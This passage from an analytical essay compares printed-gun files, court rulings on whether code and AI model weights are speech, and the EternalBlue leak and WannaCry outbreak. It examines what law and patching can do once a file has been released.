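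Designers, testers and other enthusiasts exchange files and experience online, which has improved the designs and their documentation. In *Lawsuits, Rivalries, and Trolls*, Basra (2024) describes many of these people as hobbyists who like the engineering or the look of the guns, although the movement also has a strong libertarian streak. The designs therefore keep improving whether or not anyone uses them for crime. When YouTube and Reddit tightened their rules, the community moved its files and discussions to services such as Odysee and Rocket.Chat.

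Duygu died in 2021. The FGC-9 remained the most common printed gun worldwide in Dass's 2025 survey, although other designers had by then published designs that were supposedly easier to make. Even if Duygu had lived, he could not have withdrawn the copies and variants that other people held. Some countries now target people who have the files. *Mitigating the proliferation of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists Australia, Canada and Singapore among the states that have criminalized digital gun blueprints.

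### Arrests, seizures and shootings

Schaufelbühl and colleagues, mainly at the University of Lausanne and the Small Arms Survey, searched news articles, police announcements and social media for cases involving printed guns or gun parts. They found 186 between 2014 and August 2023: 110 in North America, 45 in Europe, 17 in Oceania, 10 in Asia, 4 in South America and none in Africa. The first was the 2014 arrest of a Japanese man who had several printed guns. The yearly total stayed in single digits until 2020 and then rose sharply.

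Police made seizures in 164 of the 186 cases. Only eight cases involved shots, including accidents and incidents in which nobody was hurt. Fully printed guns, the type the State Department had tried to suppress in 2013, appeared in 14 cases. Hybrids appeared in 64 cases, including 46 with an FGC-9, and printed frames with factory parts appeared in 87. Some cases involved more than one type.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the 2013 order kept the number of cases low before 2020. Defense Distributed was under restriction for most of that period, and the number rose after it settled with the department. But the Liberator was available throughout, and its weakness is enough to explain why so few people used it. The FGC-9, which appeared just before the rise, came from people the order had never covered. More police forces also began to publish such cases around 2021. There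 is no similar country without the order to compare with, because the files were online everywhere.

Dass's database had 165 cases in March 2024 and 325 in August 2025. Some of the additions may be older cases he found later. His 2024 total was lower than the Lausanne total although it covered seven more months, so neither count can be complete. Dass also found a sharp rise between 2020 and 2023. Both databases draw heavily on press reports, so any error from growing media interest would affect both.

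The figures cited for the United States are much larger, but they mix printed guns with others. The federal firearms agency received about 45,240 reports of suspected privately made guns that police had recovered between 2016 and 2021, including 692 in homicide or attempted homicide investigations. Ghost guns, which are privately made guns without serial numbers, include those that people assemble from kits with no printed parts. ZME Science nevertheless cites nearly 38,000 suspected ghost guns from 2017 to 2021 as evidence that seizures of printed guns are rising.

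| Source of the count | Period | What it counts | Total | Includes unprinted kit guns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaufelbühl and colleagues | 2014 to August 2023 | Cases with printed guns or parts, worldwide | 186 | No |
| Dass | 2013 to August 2025 | Cases with printed guns, worldwide | 325 | No |
| UNIDIR | January 2017 to August 2025 | Extremist incidents with printed weapons | At least 52 | No |
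| US federal firearms agency | 2016 to 2021 | Reports of recovered privately made guns | About 45,240 | Yes |

Even a count of physical guns can mislead when the owner can print more. American police forces have run buybacks, where people can hand in weapons without punishment, sometimes for a reward. One man boasted online that he had received $21,000 in gift cards for printed guns and parts made from about $50 of materials, not counting the printer. The organisers changed the rules afterwards.

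Extremists have shown more interest in printed guns than success with them. Basra's *The Future is Now* (2022) found at least nine cases since 2019 in which extremists, terrorists or paramilitaries in Europe and Australia had made printed guns or tried to. *The Growing Threat of 3D-Printed Firearms in Far Right Networks* (2025), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, counts at least 36 far-right cases, 24 of them involving lone actors. In an earlier set of 20 far-right cases, Dass found only one in which the person had fired the gun. That was presumably the 2019 attack in Halle, Germany, where a man killed two people after failing to get into a synagogue. Dass and the Center both write that he used guns with printed parts. Schaufelbühl and colleagues say that early press reports of this were untrue and have since been corrected. If they are right, none of the 20 fired a printed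 gun in an attack.

Arrest counts include many failed plots because a gun the police never find does not become a case. But an attack with a printed gun would be hard to keep out of the news, so the small number of attacks is better evidence than the number of guns. In June 2026, UNIDIR placed printed weapons on the "periphery" of the illegal arms trade, despite the growth since 2020.

Small printed parts may do more damage than whole printed guns. In two of the eight Lausanne cases where shots were fired, someone had fitted an ordinary semi-automatic gun with a printed device that made it fire continuously. Dass describes killings by American teenagers who used pistols with such devices, but does not say which devices were printed.

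The most famous killing with a printed gun was that of Brian Thompson, chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York in December 2024. *Printing Violence* (2025), a report by the gun-control group Everytown, describes the weapon as homemade, with a printed frame and silencer. It had no serial number, according to Dass (2024). Factory-made guns are easy to get in the United States, so the printed parts probably helped the killer more by making the gun hard to trace than by providing access to a gun.

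In Myanmar, by contrast, some civilian rebels made FGC-9s after the military coup of February 2021 because they lacked factory-made weapons. *Myanmar Rebels Rely on 3D Printed Guns to Fight Military Junta* refers to "huge numbers" but gives no count. Schaufelbühl and colleagues cite a report of rebels using the gun and a video that allegedly shows one in combat. Whether this counts as harm depends on one's view of the rebellion, but the file let people arm themselves who would otherwise have struggled to get weapons.

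Right-wing extremists in Europe usually have more ways to get a gun. In *Buy It, Steal It, Print It*, Pauwels and Herbach studied 118 cases between 2019 and 2024 in which these extremists acquired guns. Some owned them legally, some bought them on the black market, some stole them from soldiers or the police, and others made their own. If the FGC-9 files had vanished, some of those who printed a gun would have turned to another source, and some would have given up.

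## Can the law forbid sharing code or model weights?

Eric Corley, whose website offered DeCSS, and Defense Distributed, the group behind the Liberator, both argued in court that a computer file is a form of writing. They said the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", therefore protects people who publish such files. An AI developer could make the same argument if the government ordered it to withhold its weights.

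A US court first asks whether the First Amendment covers the file at all. If not, the government may restrict the file for almost any sensible reason. If so, the court asks whether the rule targets the file's message or its effect, which determines how strong the government's reason must be. A ban on articles criticising DVD encryption would target a message, so the government would need a compelling reason and would have to show that no milder rule would work. Few laws pass this test, called strict scrutiny. A ban on programs that decrypt DVDs targets an effect, so it faces intermediate scrutiny. The government then needs only an important reason, provided that the rule does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

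Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which include rules that make a publisher get permission in advance. Under such a rule, an official who dislikes a publication can stop it by never acting on the application.

### Encryption code and DeCSS

The early cases concerned encryption software, which US export rules restricted in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, needed permission to publish an encryption algorithm he called Snuffle. The State Department refused permission for both the program's source code and the academic paper describing the algorithm. Source code is the text that programmers write and read, which is translated into ones and zeros, called object code, for a computer to run. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts that a district court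 treated all of this material as speech, including the object code. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that the source code was speech but did not decide whether object code was too. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations, and that they do not lose protection because a computer can also run it. The dissenting judge called encryption source code "a building tool".

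The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. According to Rozenshtein, the department settled before the rehearing and let Bernstein post both the paper and the code. *Bernstein* therefore binds no court, although programmers often cite it as the case that established that code is speech.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000), a Sixth Circuit decision, binds courts in that region. A professor wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They thought courts should consider a program's practical function only when weighing the government's reason for the rule.

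The law professor Orin Kerr objected that everything conveys information about itself. For example, he argued, handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works, and robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach bank robbery. His objection is persuasive against a rule that all source code is speech, but weaker against *Bernstein*, where the judges had evidence that cryptographers used code to state hypotheses and review one another's work.

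The Second Circuit considered DeCSS in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) and distinguished code by its audience, as Krause (2026) explains in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. A programmer's command to a computer is never speech. A program that an ordinary customer runs may or may not be speech. Code that one programmer passes to another is speech, in source or object form, because the recipient can learn from it.

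The judges agreed with Corley that code counts as speech, but he still lost the case. They held that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act applied to DeCSS only because the program could make a computer decrypt a DVD, not because of anything it might teach a programmer. They applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the order, giving no weight to the "momentary intercession of human action" needed to start the program. The government can thus forbid people to publish a file that counts as speech if it is targeting what the file does and has a good enough reason.

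### The gun files, 2015 to 2018

Defense Distributed sued the State Department in April 2015, arguing that requiring approval before publication was a prior restraint. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit kept the restriction in place because nobody could recall the files, but it did not say whether they were speech. Von Sohsten (2026) explains in *Is Code Protected Speech?* that the majority considered only the balance of harms and the public interest, two of the four factors for a temporary order. Judge Jones objected in dissent that the department could refuse a licence for almost any reason, with no meaningful review by a court, defects that make a licensing scheme unconstitutional if it governs speech.

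The majority's reasoning has no obvious limit, though it is attractive in a single emergency. If the harm from a permanent release always outweighs a temporary loss of speech, the government can win every preliminary ruling for years without defending its rule on the merits.

In 2018 the government settled and agreed to let the group distribute its files. A State Department spokesman later said that the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably have lost on First Amendment grounds. His statement is useful evidence of what the government's lawyers thought, but it doesn't carry the legal weight of a court ruling.

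Several states then sued to stop the release, and on 31 July 2018 a federal judge in Seattle issued a temporary restraining order, mainly because the department had probably skipped steps that Congress requires it to take before loosening export controls. Defense Distributed had already put the files online briefly, and activists not bound by the order immediately reposted them. From August to November, the company mailed the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards.

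### The Third Circuit's decision of 12 February 2026

New Jersey's attorney general had also written to Defense Distributed that July, threatening to sue unless it stopped publishing the files for state residents. In November 2018 the state made it a crime to give digital instructions for printing a gun or gun part to anyone in New Jersey who lacks a manufacturer's licence. The law's definition of "distribute" includes displaying a file online.

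Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files, challenged both the letter and the law. The courts spent much of the next five years deciding where to hold the case. A Texas court dismissed it in January 2019, the Fifth Circuit revived it in 2020, and in April 2021 the Texas court transferred the New Jersey claims to New Jersey. A year later the Fifth Circuit ruled that the transfer was wrong, but it could only ask the New Jersey court to return the case, and that court refused three times. In September 2023 the New Jersey court dismissed the complaint and invited the challengers to add facts about their files. They declined and appealed.

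A unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, agreed with the other appeals courts that the First Amendment can cover code. But the panel's opinion, by Judge Cheryl Krause, held that a court cannot assume it does, because code makes machines act. Anyone who claims protection must show that the particular use the law restricts communicates ideas. Code with "no expressive purpose, use, or intent" falls outside the First Amendment.

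Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison with a musical score. She reasoned that playing or composing music always expresses something, whereas a program can carry out a task without expressing anything. She also rejected the challengers' fallback argument that their files were information and therefore speech. Courts have treated aeronautical charts, which are full of information, as tools like a compass. She pointed out that laws against distributing viruses and ransomware would be hard to defend if all code were speech in the strong sense the challengers wanted.

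Instead of setting a general rule, Krause told courts to consider five factors: the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what, if anything, it communicates. She did not apply these factors to the gun files, because the complaint had two gaps.

The challengers had not said which of their files the New Jersey law restricted. Their list ranged from printable models to plain-text notes about federal gun law, and New Jersey's law does not restrict the notes. Even files "concerning" the Liberator might contain only the pistol's history. The challengers also had not described what the restricted files expressed. They claimed that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", and that the files were "mere information stores" that do nothing by themselves. Krause wanted facts about how people used particular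 files and what they learned from them.

The challengers' other claims also failed. They said the law violated the right to bear arms, but did not allege that any of them had tried and failed to print a gun. They also called the law too vague, because what "may be used" to program a printer depends on the programmer's skill. Krause answered that the law depends on what the file can do, which a jury can decide from evidence.

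The court found that these challengers had not pleaded enough to raise the constitutional question. Some commentators have read too much into that ruling. Everytown's legal arm headed its commentary *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) took nearly the opposite view, that technology companies now have a better chance of protecting their code. A more careful complaint might succeed for some files, since hobbyists open design files, study them and improve them, much like the programmers in *Corley*. That argument would be harder to make for a file that is ready to feed into a printer.

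Defense Distributed argues in its Supreme Court petition that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree. They differ mainly over who has to prove what. Under the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger*, published source code is protected from the start, and the government must justify its rule. In the Third Circuit, the publisher must first show that the code is expressive, and if he cannot, the state has almost nothing to justify. But the petition's first question is about the case's transfer from Texas, which the justices could decide without addressing code.

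New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that the Court asked the state to respond on 24 September and that the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The request suggests that at least one justice was interested, although the Court turns down most petitions. It had not ruled on this one by the start of December.

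### New state laws and a fight over Florida

States are passing laws while this question remains unsettled. Homeland Security Newswire's *More States Restrict 3D-Printed Firearms* lists six that tightened their rules on printed or unserialized guns in 2026: Colorado, Maine, New Jersey, New York, Virginia and Washington. Not all of these laws restrict files. Maine's, for instance, requires serial numbers on homemade guns.

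New Jersey already punished distribution of gun files, and on 12 January it made possession a crime too. BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, has published differing summaries of the proposal. In one version, the person must intend to make a gun. In the other, knowingly possessing the files without a licence is enough, and the penalty is up to 18 months in prison and a $10,000 fine. A journalist who kept a copy for an article would be guilty only under the broader version.

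New York's new law covers distribution and possession too. The original bill made both felonies, and EFF, a digital-rights group that had represented Bernstein, warned that researchers, artists and journalists with no plan to print a gun could face charges. Legislators reduced the offences to misdemeanours. Colorado dropped a similar proposal over First Amendment concerns. The Washington Examiner's *Gun rights groups sue New York over Glock ban* reports a challenge to the state's ban on Glock pistols, but that suit is about the right to bear arms.

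California is using civil law against the successors of Defense Distributed. The San Francisco City Attorney (2026) reports that the city and the state sued Gatalog, a group of websites and people, on 6 February, accusing it of illegally distributing gun code. The California Attorney General's complaint, *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, names a man it identifies as Ivan the Troll, the designer who had spoken for the network. Although the network had no headquarters or leader, it evidently had members and companies that a state could find and sue.

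One of those companies, CTRLPew, sued California's officials five days later in Florida, where it is based. On 27 February a federal judge there adopted the Third Circuit's five factors and refused temporary relief, because CTRLPew had not supplied enough facts to apply them. AmmoLand's *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs have since widened the suit. They object to California policing what a Floridian publishes for other Floridians, but do not dispute its power over people who make, sell or share guns within the state. If they win, California could still prosecute residents who print guns, but it would have much less control over the websites that supply the files.

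### Are model weights speech?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote his 2024 article in reply to a group of civil-society organisations and academics. The group, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, had told the US government that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment and hinder scientific discussion. They relied on the cases about source code.

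He thinks weights are more like object code. Anyone with basic Python can read the short program that defines a small model, but a typical model has billions of weights, and even an expert can learn little from them without running the model or analysing it with other software. People publish weights mainly so that computers can use them to answer requests.

The Third Circuit's factors mostly favour Rozenshtein's view, as a comparison with *Bernstein* suggests.

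| Factor | Bernstein's source code | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Text that programmers can read | Billions of numbers that nobody can read directly |
| Use | Peer review and testing, as well as encryption | Mostly running or adapting the model, with some research |
| Who communicates with whom | One cryptographer with another | Usually a developer with a user's machine |
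| Purpose | To explain a method and to carry it out | Mainly to make a computer perform tasks |
| What it communicates | A precise algorithm | Very little until software analyses it |

One argument for protecting weights under the First Amendment is that they are scientific data. The amendment protects works of serious scientific value, and a seismograph's raw output is just as unreadable as weights are. Rozenshtein answers that people mainly use weights to instruct a machine. That is true of most downloads, but some researchers download a model to study how it works, and a ban on publication would stop their work too. A court might therefore find that the First Amendment covers weights but still uphold a ban, as the Second Circuit did with DeCSS.

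A more difficult reply is that a language model mostly produces text, whereas DeCSS unlocked films and a gun file shapes plastic. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because its object code is unprotected, and that users may have a similar right to use AI models. He thinks most users can exercise that right through hosted models, without needing the weights. The order against Fable 5 makes relying on hosted models less reassuring.

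A model's outputs also affect how strictly a court would examine a rule. A court would almost certainly strike down a ban on models that give unwelcome political answers, because the ban would target the content of those answers. It would be much more likely to uphold a ban on models that can break into computer systems, even though such models write their exploits as text. Legislators would do better to define dangerous models by what tests show people can do with them than by the subjects their outputs cover.

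Rozenshtein makes a further exception for people who publish weights as a protest, for example against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) regards the status of weights as unclear but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out what such protections require in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor must decide quickly, and to ban a film he must promptly go to court and prove his case there. Courts also expect clear criteria, so that officials cannot refuse whatever they dislike. The State Department's slow rulings on the gun files would probably not have met the requirement for quick decisions.

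The government has a strong reason to include these safeguards. Without them, a court that decides weights are speech could strike down the whole system, and developers could then publish everything they had been holding back. If courts instead decide that weights are not speech, the government will have lost little by including the safeguards. The main drawback is that testing a large model for dangerous capabilities is slow, so an agency with a short deadline may have to approve a model it does not yet understand.

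### Stopping a release and removing copies

A licensing system can prevent only a first release. Before release, the government knows whom to stop, but a prior restraint needs the strongest justification. After release, a state can punish distribution without requiring anyone to ask permission. Such a law is easier to defend in court but achieves less. Since Defense Distributed resumed online publication in 2020, New Jersey's law has made it turn away unlicensed people in the state. Defense Distributed claims its earlier releases led to millions of downloads, and the law gives New Jersey no way to collect those copies.

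People who pass on a file that someone else leaked may have a further defence. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected the disclosure of a phone call that someone else had illegally recorded. A website that reposted stolen weights would probably cite the case, but it would first have to show that weights are speech, as a phone conversation about a labour dispute plainly is.

A ban on possession comes closest of these measures to a recall, because it requires every holder to delete their copy. The police will usually discover the file only after seizing a computer for some other reason, so the ban mostly adds a charge against people already under investigation. A similar ban on a popular AI model would probably affect businesses most, as the rulings on DVD-copying programs did.

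## The two months between the EternalBlue patch and WannaCry

The legal orders over DeCSS and the Liberator went to people who shared a file. EternalBlue, the exploit that the Shadow Brokers leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), allowed a different response because Microsoft could patch the computers the exploit targeted. Microsoft released the patch 31 days before the leak. But the WannaCry ransomware, which appeared 28 days after the leak, still infected more than 230,000 computers, according to Kulkarni, Patil and colleagues (2018) in *EternalBlue*.

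Windows computers share files and printers over a network using a set of rules called Server Message Block (SMB), which is often on by default. The first version, SMBv1, mishandled certain messages. An attacker who could reach a computer over the network could use this flaw to run any program on it, without anyone opening an attachment or clicking a link. EternalBlue could therefore spread a worm, a program that copies itself between machines.

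The NSA used the exploit more selectively. The Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a Washington Post story from May 2017, quotes a former employee who called the intelligence it produced "unreal". In the early years EternalBlue often crashed the computers it targeted, which earned it the nickname EternalBlueScreen, and NSA hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. Some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw, but the agency kept using it for more than five years. Another former employee said that if a target had discovered the exploit and turned it on the United States, the whole Defense Department would have been vulnerable.

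### The theft and the warning to Microsoft

The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, when they announced an auction of stolen hacking tools and, as proof, released some that broke into commercial firewalls. The auction failed. In January 2017 the group posted screenshots listing code-named files from an NSA kit for attacking Windows, which contained EternalBlue. Nobody has established publicly how the group got the tools. Former officials told the Washington Post that the tools were identical to ones allegedly taken by Harold Martin, an NSA contractor whom the FBI arrested in 2016.

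Microsoft cancelled its monthly security updates for February 2017, and on 14 March it released MS17-010, the security bulletin with the patch for EternalBlue. The Shadow Brokers had not yet published any code or description that would have led Microsoft to the flaw. Russo, in an analysis for Indiana University, therefore inferred that the January screenshots had prompted the NSA to warn the company.

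The Washington Post's sources confirmed that the NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, but they did not confirm when. According to a former senior official in the Obama administration, the discussion began with the leak in August 2016, and the government decided to tell the affected companies because the exploits had lost much of their intelligence value. The NSA did not answer the newspaper's questions.

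A warning to Microsoft is by far the most likely explanation for the patch, although neither the NSA nor Microsoft had confirmed it when the Post published its story. *Microsoft says it has fixed exploits leaked by Shadow Brokers in March* (Paganini, 2017) reports that just after the April leak, the company told The Intercept, a news site, that only reporters had contacted it about "the materials released by Shadow Brokers". This seems to contradict the account, but it does not rule out a warning about the flaw itself before the group released the exploit.

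How we judge both organisations depends partly on when the NSA warned Microsoft. If it did so in August 2016, users waited about seven months for a patch while thieves held a working exploit. If the NSA waited until January, Microsoft produced the patch in about two months. Microsoft may have cancelled its February update because the patch was not ready, but it may have had another reason.

| Date | Event | Time before WannaCry | Basis |
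|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | First Shadow Brokers leak | About nine months | Public posting |
| January 2017 | Screenshots of the Windows kit | About four months | Public posting |
| Between August 2016 and March 2017 | NSA warns Microsoft | Unknown | Mostly unnamed officials; timing inferred |
| February 2017 | Microsoft cancels its monthly update | About three months | Public; any link to the flaw inferred |
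| 14 March 2017 | MS17-010 | 59 days | Public bulletin |
| 14 April 2017 | EternalBlue leaks | 28 days | Public posting |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry | None | Public event |

### DoublePulsar infections before WannaCry

The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on Good Friday, in a collection of 30 exploits and seven other tools. Some security researchers called it a Windows apocalypse. The same day, Microsoft announced that it had already fixed most of the flaws in the products it still supported. Rash (2017) pointed out in *NSA Bank System Tracking Revealed in Shadow Brokers' Zero-Day List* that some of the fixes were nearly a decade old.

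The collection also contained DoublePulsar, a backdoor, or hidden way into a computer. An attacker could use EternalBlue to break in and leave DoublePulsar behind to load other software later. The backdoor answered a particular network request in a recognisable way, so researchers could look for infected machines by sending that request to addresses across the internet.

Their counts for the weeks before WannaCry range from about 15,000 to more than 400,000. The Register's *Script kiddies pwn 1000s of Windows boxes using leaked NSA hack tools* (2017) reported the lowest, from a preliminary search by Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group. The highest appears in Check Point Research's *BROKERS IN THE SHADOWS* (2017). Most of the others come from Below0Day's *DoublePulsar Global Implants* and Computing's *'Beautiful' NSA hacking tool DoublePulsar infects almost 200,000 Windows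 PCs*.

| Date in 2017 | Who counted | Infected machines |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April | Below0Day | 30,626 |
| 20 April | Tentler, preliminary search | 15,196 |
| 21 April | Below0Day | 56,586 |
| 21 April | BinaryEdge | 106,410 |
| 23 April | Tentler | About 143,000 |
| 24 April | BinaryEdge | 183,107 |
| 26 April | BinaryEdge | More than 344,000 |
| Before 12 May | Check Point Research, scan not named | More than 400,000 |

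Much of the range reflects real growth. BinaryEdge, a Swiss company that repeated its scan daily, found 72% more infected machines on 24 April than on 21 April. At that rate, the total doubles in just under four days. But growth cannot explain why BinaryEdge found nearly twice as many as Below0Day on the same day, or why Tentler's first search found half as many as Below0Day had found two days earlier. The scans probably differed in which addresses they covered and how long they waited for a response.

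DoublePulsar also existed only in a computer's memory, so restarting the machine removed it, as Threatpost's *NSA's DoublePulsar Kernel Exploit In Use Internet-Wide* explained. Each scan therefore missed machines that had restarted since being infected, and a running total would exceed any single scan. Check Point's figure may be such a total. It calls for some caution because the company sells protection against these attacks, though the count from BinaryEdge's last scan was not far below it.

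Ars Technica reported speculation that a widely used detection script was flagging clean machines, and Microsoft said it doubted the infection counts. Before Microsoft commented, Tentler had checked about 50 flagged addresses by hand and found the backdoor at every one. If 6% of the flagged machines had been clean, a random sample of 50 would have included at least one of them more than 95% of the time. A large error is therefore unlikely, unless his manual test had the same fault as the script. Jake Williams, who runs the security firm Rendition Infosec and blogs as MalwareJake (2017), also suspected the numbers were inflated until his firm's scans found the backdoor on at least 3% of machines that exposed SMB to the internet.

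Reports also confused reachable machines with vulnerable ones. SC Media's *DoublePulsar malware spreading rapidly in the wild following Shadow Brokers dump* called the 5.2 million machines in one Below0Day scan vulnerable, but SecurityWeek's *Hackers Are Using NSA's DoublePulsar Backdoor in Attacks* makes clear that the scan counted machines whose SMB service anyone could reach. Many of them presumably had the patch. The difference between the two groups may explain why Tentler reported infections on about 3% of reachable machines and soon afterwards on about 25% of vulnerable ones. None of these scans could reach computers inside private networks, where an attacker might spread from a single infected machine.

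The attackers were probably people who had downloaded the NSA's tools, not the NSA itself, which avoids such conspicuous campaigns. Instructions and videos appeared online within days, and Williams said some of the exploits needed little more than a target's address. Check Point recorded the first large wave of attacks on its customers on 21 April, a week after the leak. Before the end of April, Threatpost warned that ransomware might soon follow.

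One group used EternalBlue to install Adylkuzz, a program that made victims' computers generate cryptocurrency. The Gendarmerie nationale, a French police force, notes that Adylkuzz also closed the flaw on each machine it infected, which protected that machine from WannaCry. The criminals presumably did this to keep rivals out.

In late April the firm Countercept released a script that could remove the DoublePulsar backdoor from any infected machine over the internet. Help Net Security's *Script for remote DoublePulsar backdoor removal available* warned that using it on other people's computers was technically illegal in most countries. Researchers therefore had a way to delete copies of DoublePulsar from strangers' machines, which nobody had for DeCSS or the Liberator files, but in most countries they had no legal authority to use it. Removing the backdoor also would not have closed the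 flaw that EternalBlue exploited, so attackers could have broken in again.

### Why so many computers lacked the patch

The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, examined WannaCry's effect on the National Health Service (NHS) in England in its *Investigation* (2017). NHS Digital, which was responsible for national health computer systems, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts, which run hospitals and other services, to install the patch. Yet every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected had computers without the patch or with versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported.

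Windows XP was the best-known of these unsupported versions. In 2014 the government had told trusts to make plans to replace it by April 2015, but about 5% of NHS computers and equipment still used it when WannaCry struck. Microsoft released a patch for XP only after the attack. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch had been available for 59 days, so replacing every XP machine would not have prevented most of the infections. This does not show that XP was safer, since more than 90% of NHS devices ran Windows 7.

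The Department of Health had no formal way to find out whether trusts had acted on the alerts. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. However, it could not order them to fix anything. On the day of the attack, officials required trusts to confirm by midnight that they had installed the patch. By Sunday evening, 44% of general practices had the necessary patches, although some may have installed them earlier.

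Hospitals could not update some of their equipment themselves. Certain MRI scanners, for example, had Windows XP built in, and their suppliers managed the software, often with poor support. A trust could disconnect such a scanner from the network, but staff might then have to pass on the results by hand. Factories have a similar problem when an old computer controls a machine, because an update may mean stopping production and waiting for the supplier.

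Many businesses delayed the patch deliberately. According to Rash, IT departments often held back updates for up to several months to make sure they did not break anything. This is sensible for routine updates, since a faulty one can stop a company's own software from working. But a company that tested every update for two months would still have been testing MS17-010 on the morning of 12 May.

Unlicensed copies of Windows probably increased the number of exposed machines. Their owners may turn off updates for fear that Microsoft will detect the copy, or may have installed an altered version that cannot update properly. It is unclear how many of WannaCry's victims lacked the patch for these reasons.

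Larger NHS trusts seem to have been more vulnerable. Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 employed more staff than the median trust. Some trusts told the auditors that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows, and the worm could also reach more machines on a large network. The auditors found no clear link between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership. Inspectors had rated leadership inadequate at 12% of infected trusts and 7% of other NHS organisations, but the 12% was only four trusts, and the inspections had not focused on cybersecurity.

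Luck also mattered. Twenty-nine of the infected trusts were in just two NHS regions, which NHS England thinks the worm reached earlier in the day, before a researcher stopped it. Some trusts that escaped may have been just as badly patched, and some may have blocked outside SMB traffic at their firewalls, which the auditors say would have protected even an unpatched organisation.

Goodin writes in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that NSA officials also failed to tell the public how serious the flaw was. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought that disclosure to Microsoft had worked but that a senior official should have told everyone to protect themselves. Microsoft rated the update critical, but most administrators could not have known that thieves already had a working exploit for the flaw. A public warning might have persuaded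 some administrators to install the update without the usual tests. It would also have shown other attackers which part of the update to study, but that seems a smaller danger than leaving administrators uninformed, since the Shadow Brokers could publish the finished exploit at any time.

### If the leak had come before the patch

Critics of the NSA asked the Washington Post what would have happened if Microsoft had not had a patch ready. Even a fully updated Windows 7 computer would have been open to attack. Its owner could have turned off SMBv1 or blocked it at a firewall, but many offices depended on SMB to share files. Microsoft would have had to write and test a patch while attackers were exploiting the flaw. Four days after the leak, Below0Day found more than 30,000 infected machines.

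If Microsoft had published an emergency patch two weeks after the leak and WannaCry had still appeared on 12 May, users would have had 14 days to install it instead of 59. An organisation that updates its computers every 30 days, on a schedule unrelated to the patch, would certainly have updated within 59 days but would have had only a 47% chance of doing so within 14. The real difference could have been smaller if the emergency had made people update faster, or larger if criminals had built a worm sooner because nearly every Windows computer was open to it.

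The early patch did not prevent WannaCry, but it probably kept the outbreak much smaller. It was possible only because someone learned of the theft in time and knew which company could repair the flaw. Anthropic has restricted Mythos 5 to trusted partners doing defensive work, which could give defenders a similar head start if they fix the flaws they find before attackers get an equally capable model.

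### The dispute over stockpiling flaws

The NSA might have prevented much more harm by telling Microsoft years earlier. The Conversation argues that disclosure five years before the attack would have given users far more time to update. Microsoft still supported Windows XP then, so the machines that had no patch in April 2017 could have received one. Some owners would still not have installed it. Sean Dillon, the researcher who first analysed DoublePulsar, told Threatpost that he still found computers everywhere without a similar critical patch from 2008.

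Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, used WannaCry to attack the government practice of "stockpiling" software flaws. Fortune (2017) reports that he compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison conveys the embarrassment but is misleading about the danger. The military knows when a missile is missing, and a thief can fire it only once. The NSA still has an exploit after someone copies it, and thousands of people can then use it at the same time. But unlike a missile, an exploit can be made useless by the software company against every computer that installs a patch.

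Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, said that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". Other governments would keep their own exploits, and the United States would lose intelligence that it could not easily get another way. Keith Alexander, a former NSA director, said the government reported about 90% of the flaws it found to the affected companies. In *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, Schneier cites 91% from Alexander's successor, Michael Rogers. These percentages count a minor flaw in an obscure program the same as one in nearly every Windows computer. An agency could disclose 90% of the flaws it finds and still keep those that would do the most damage if they leaked.

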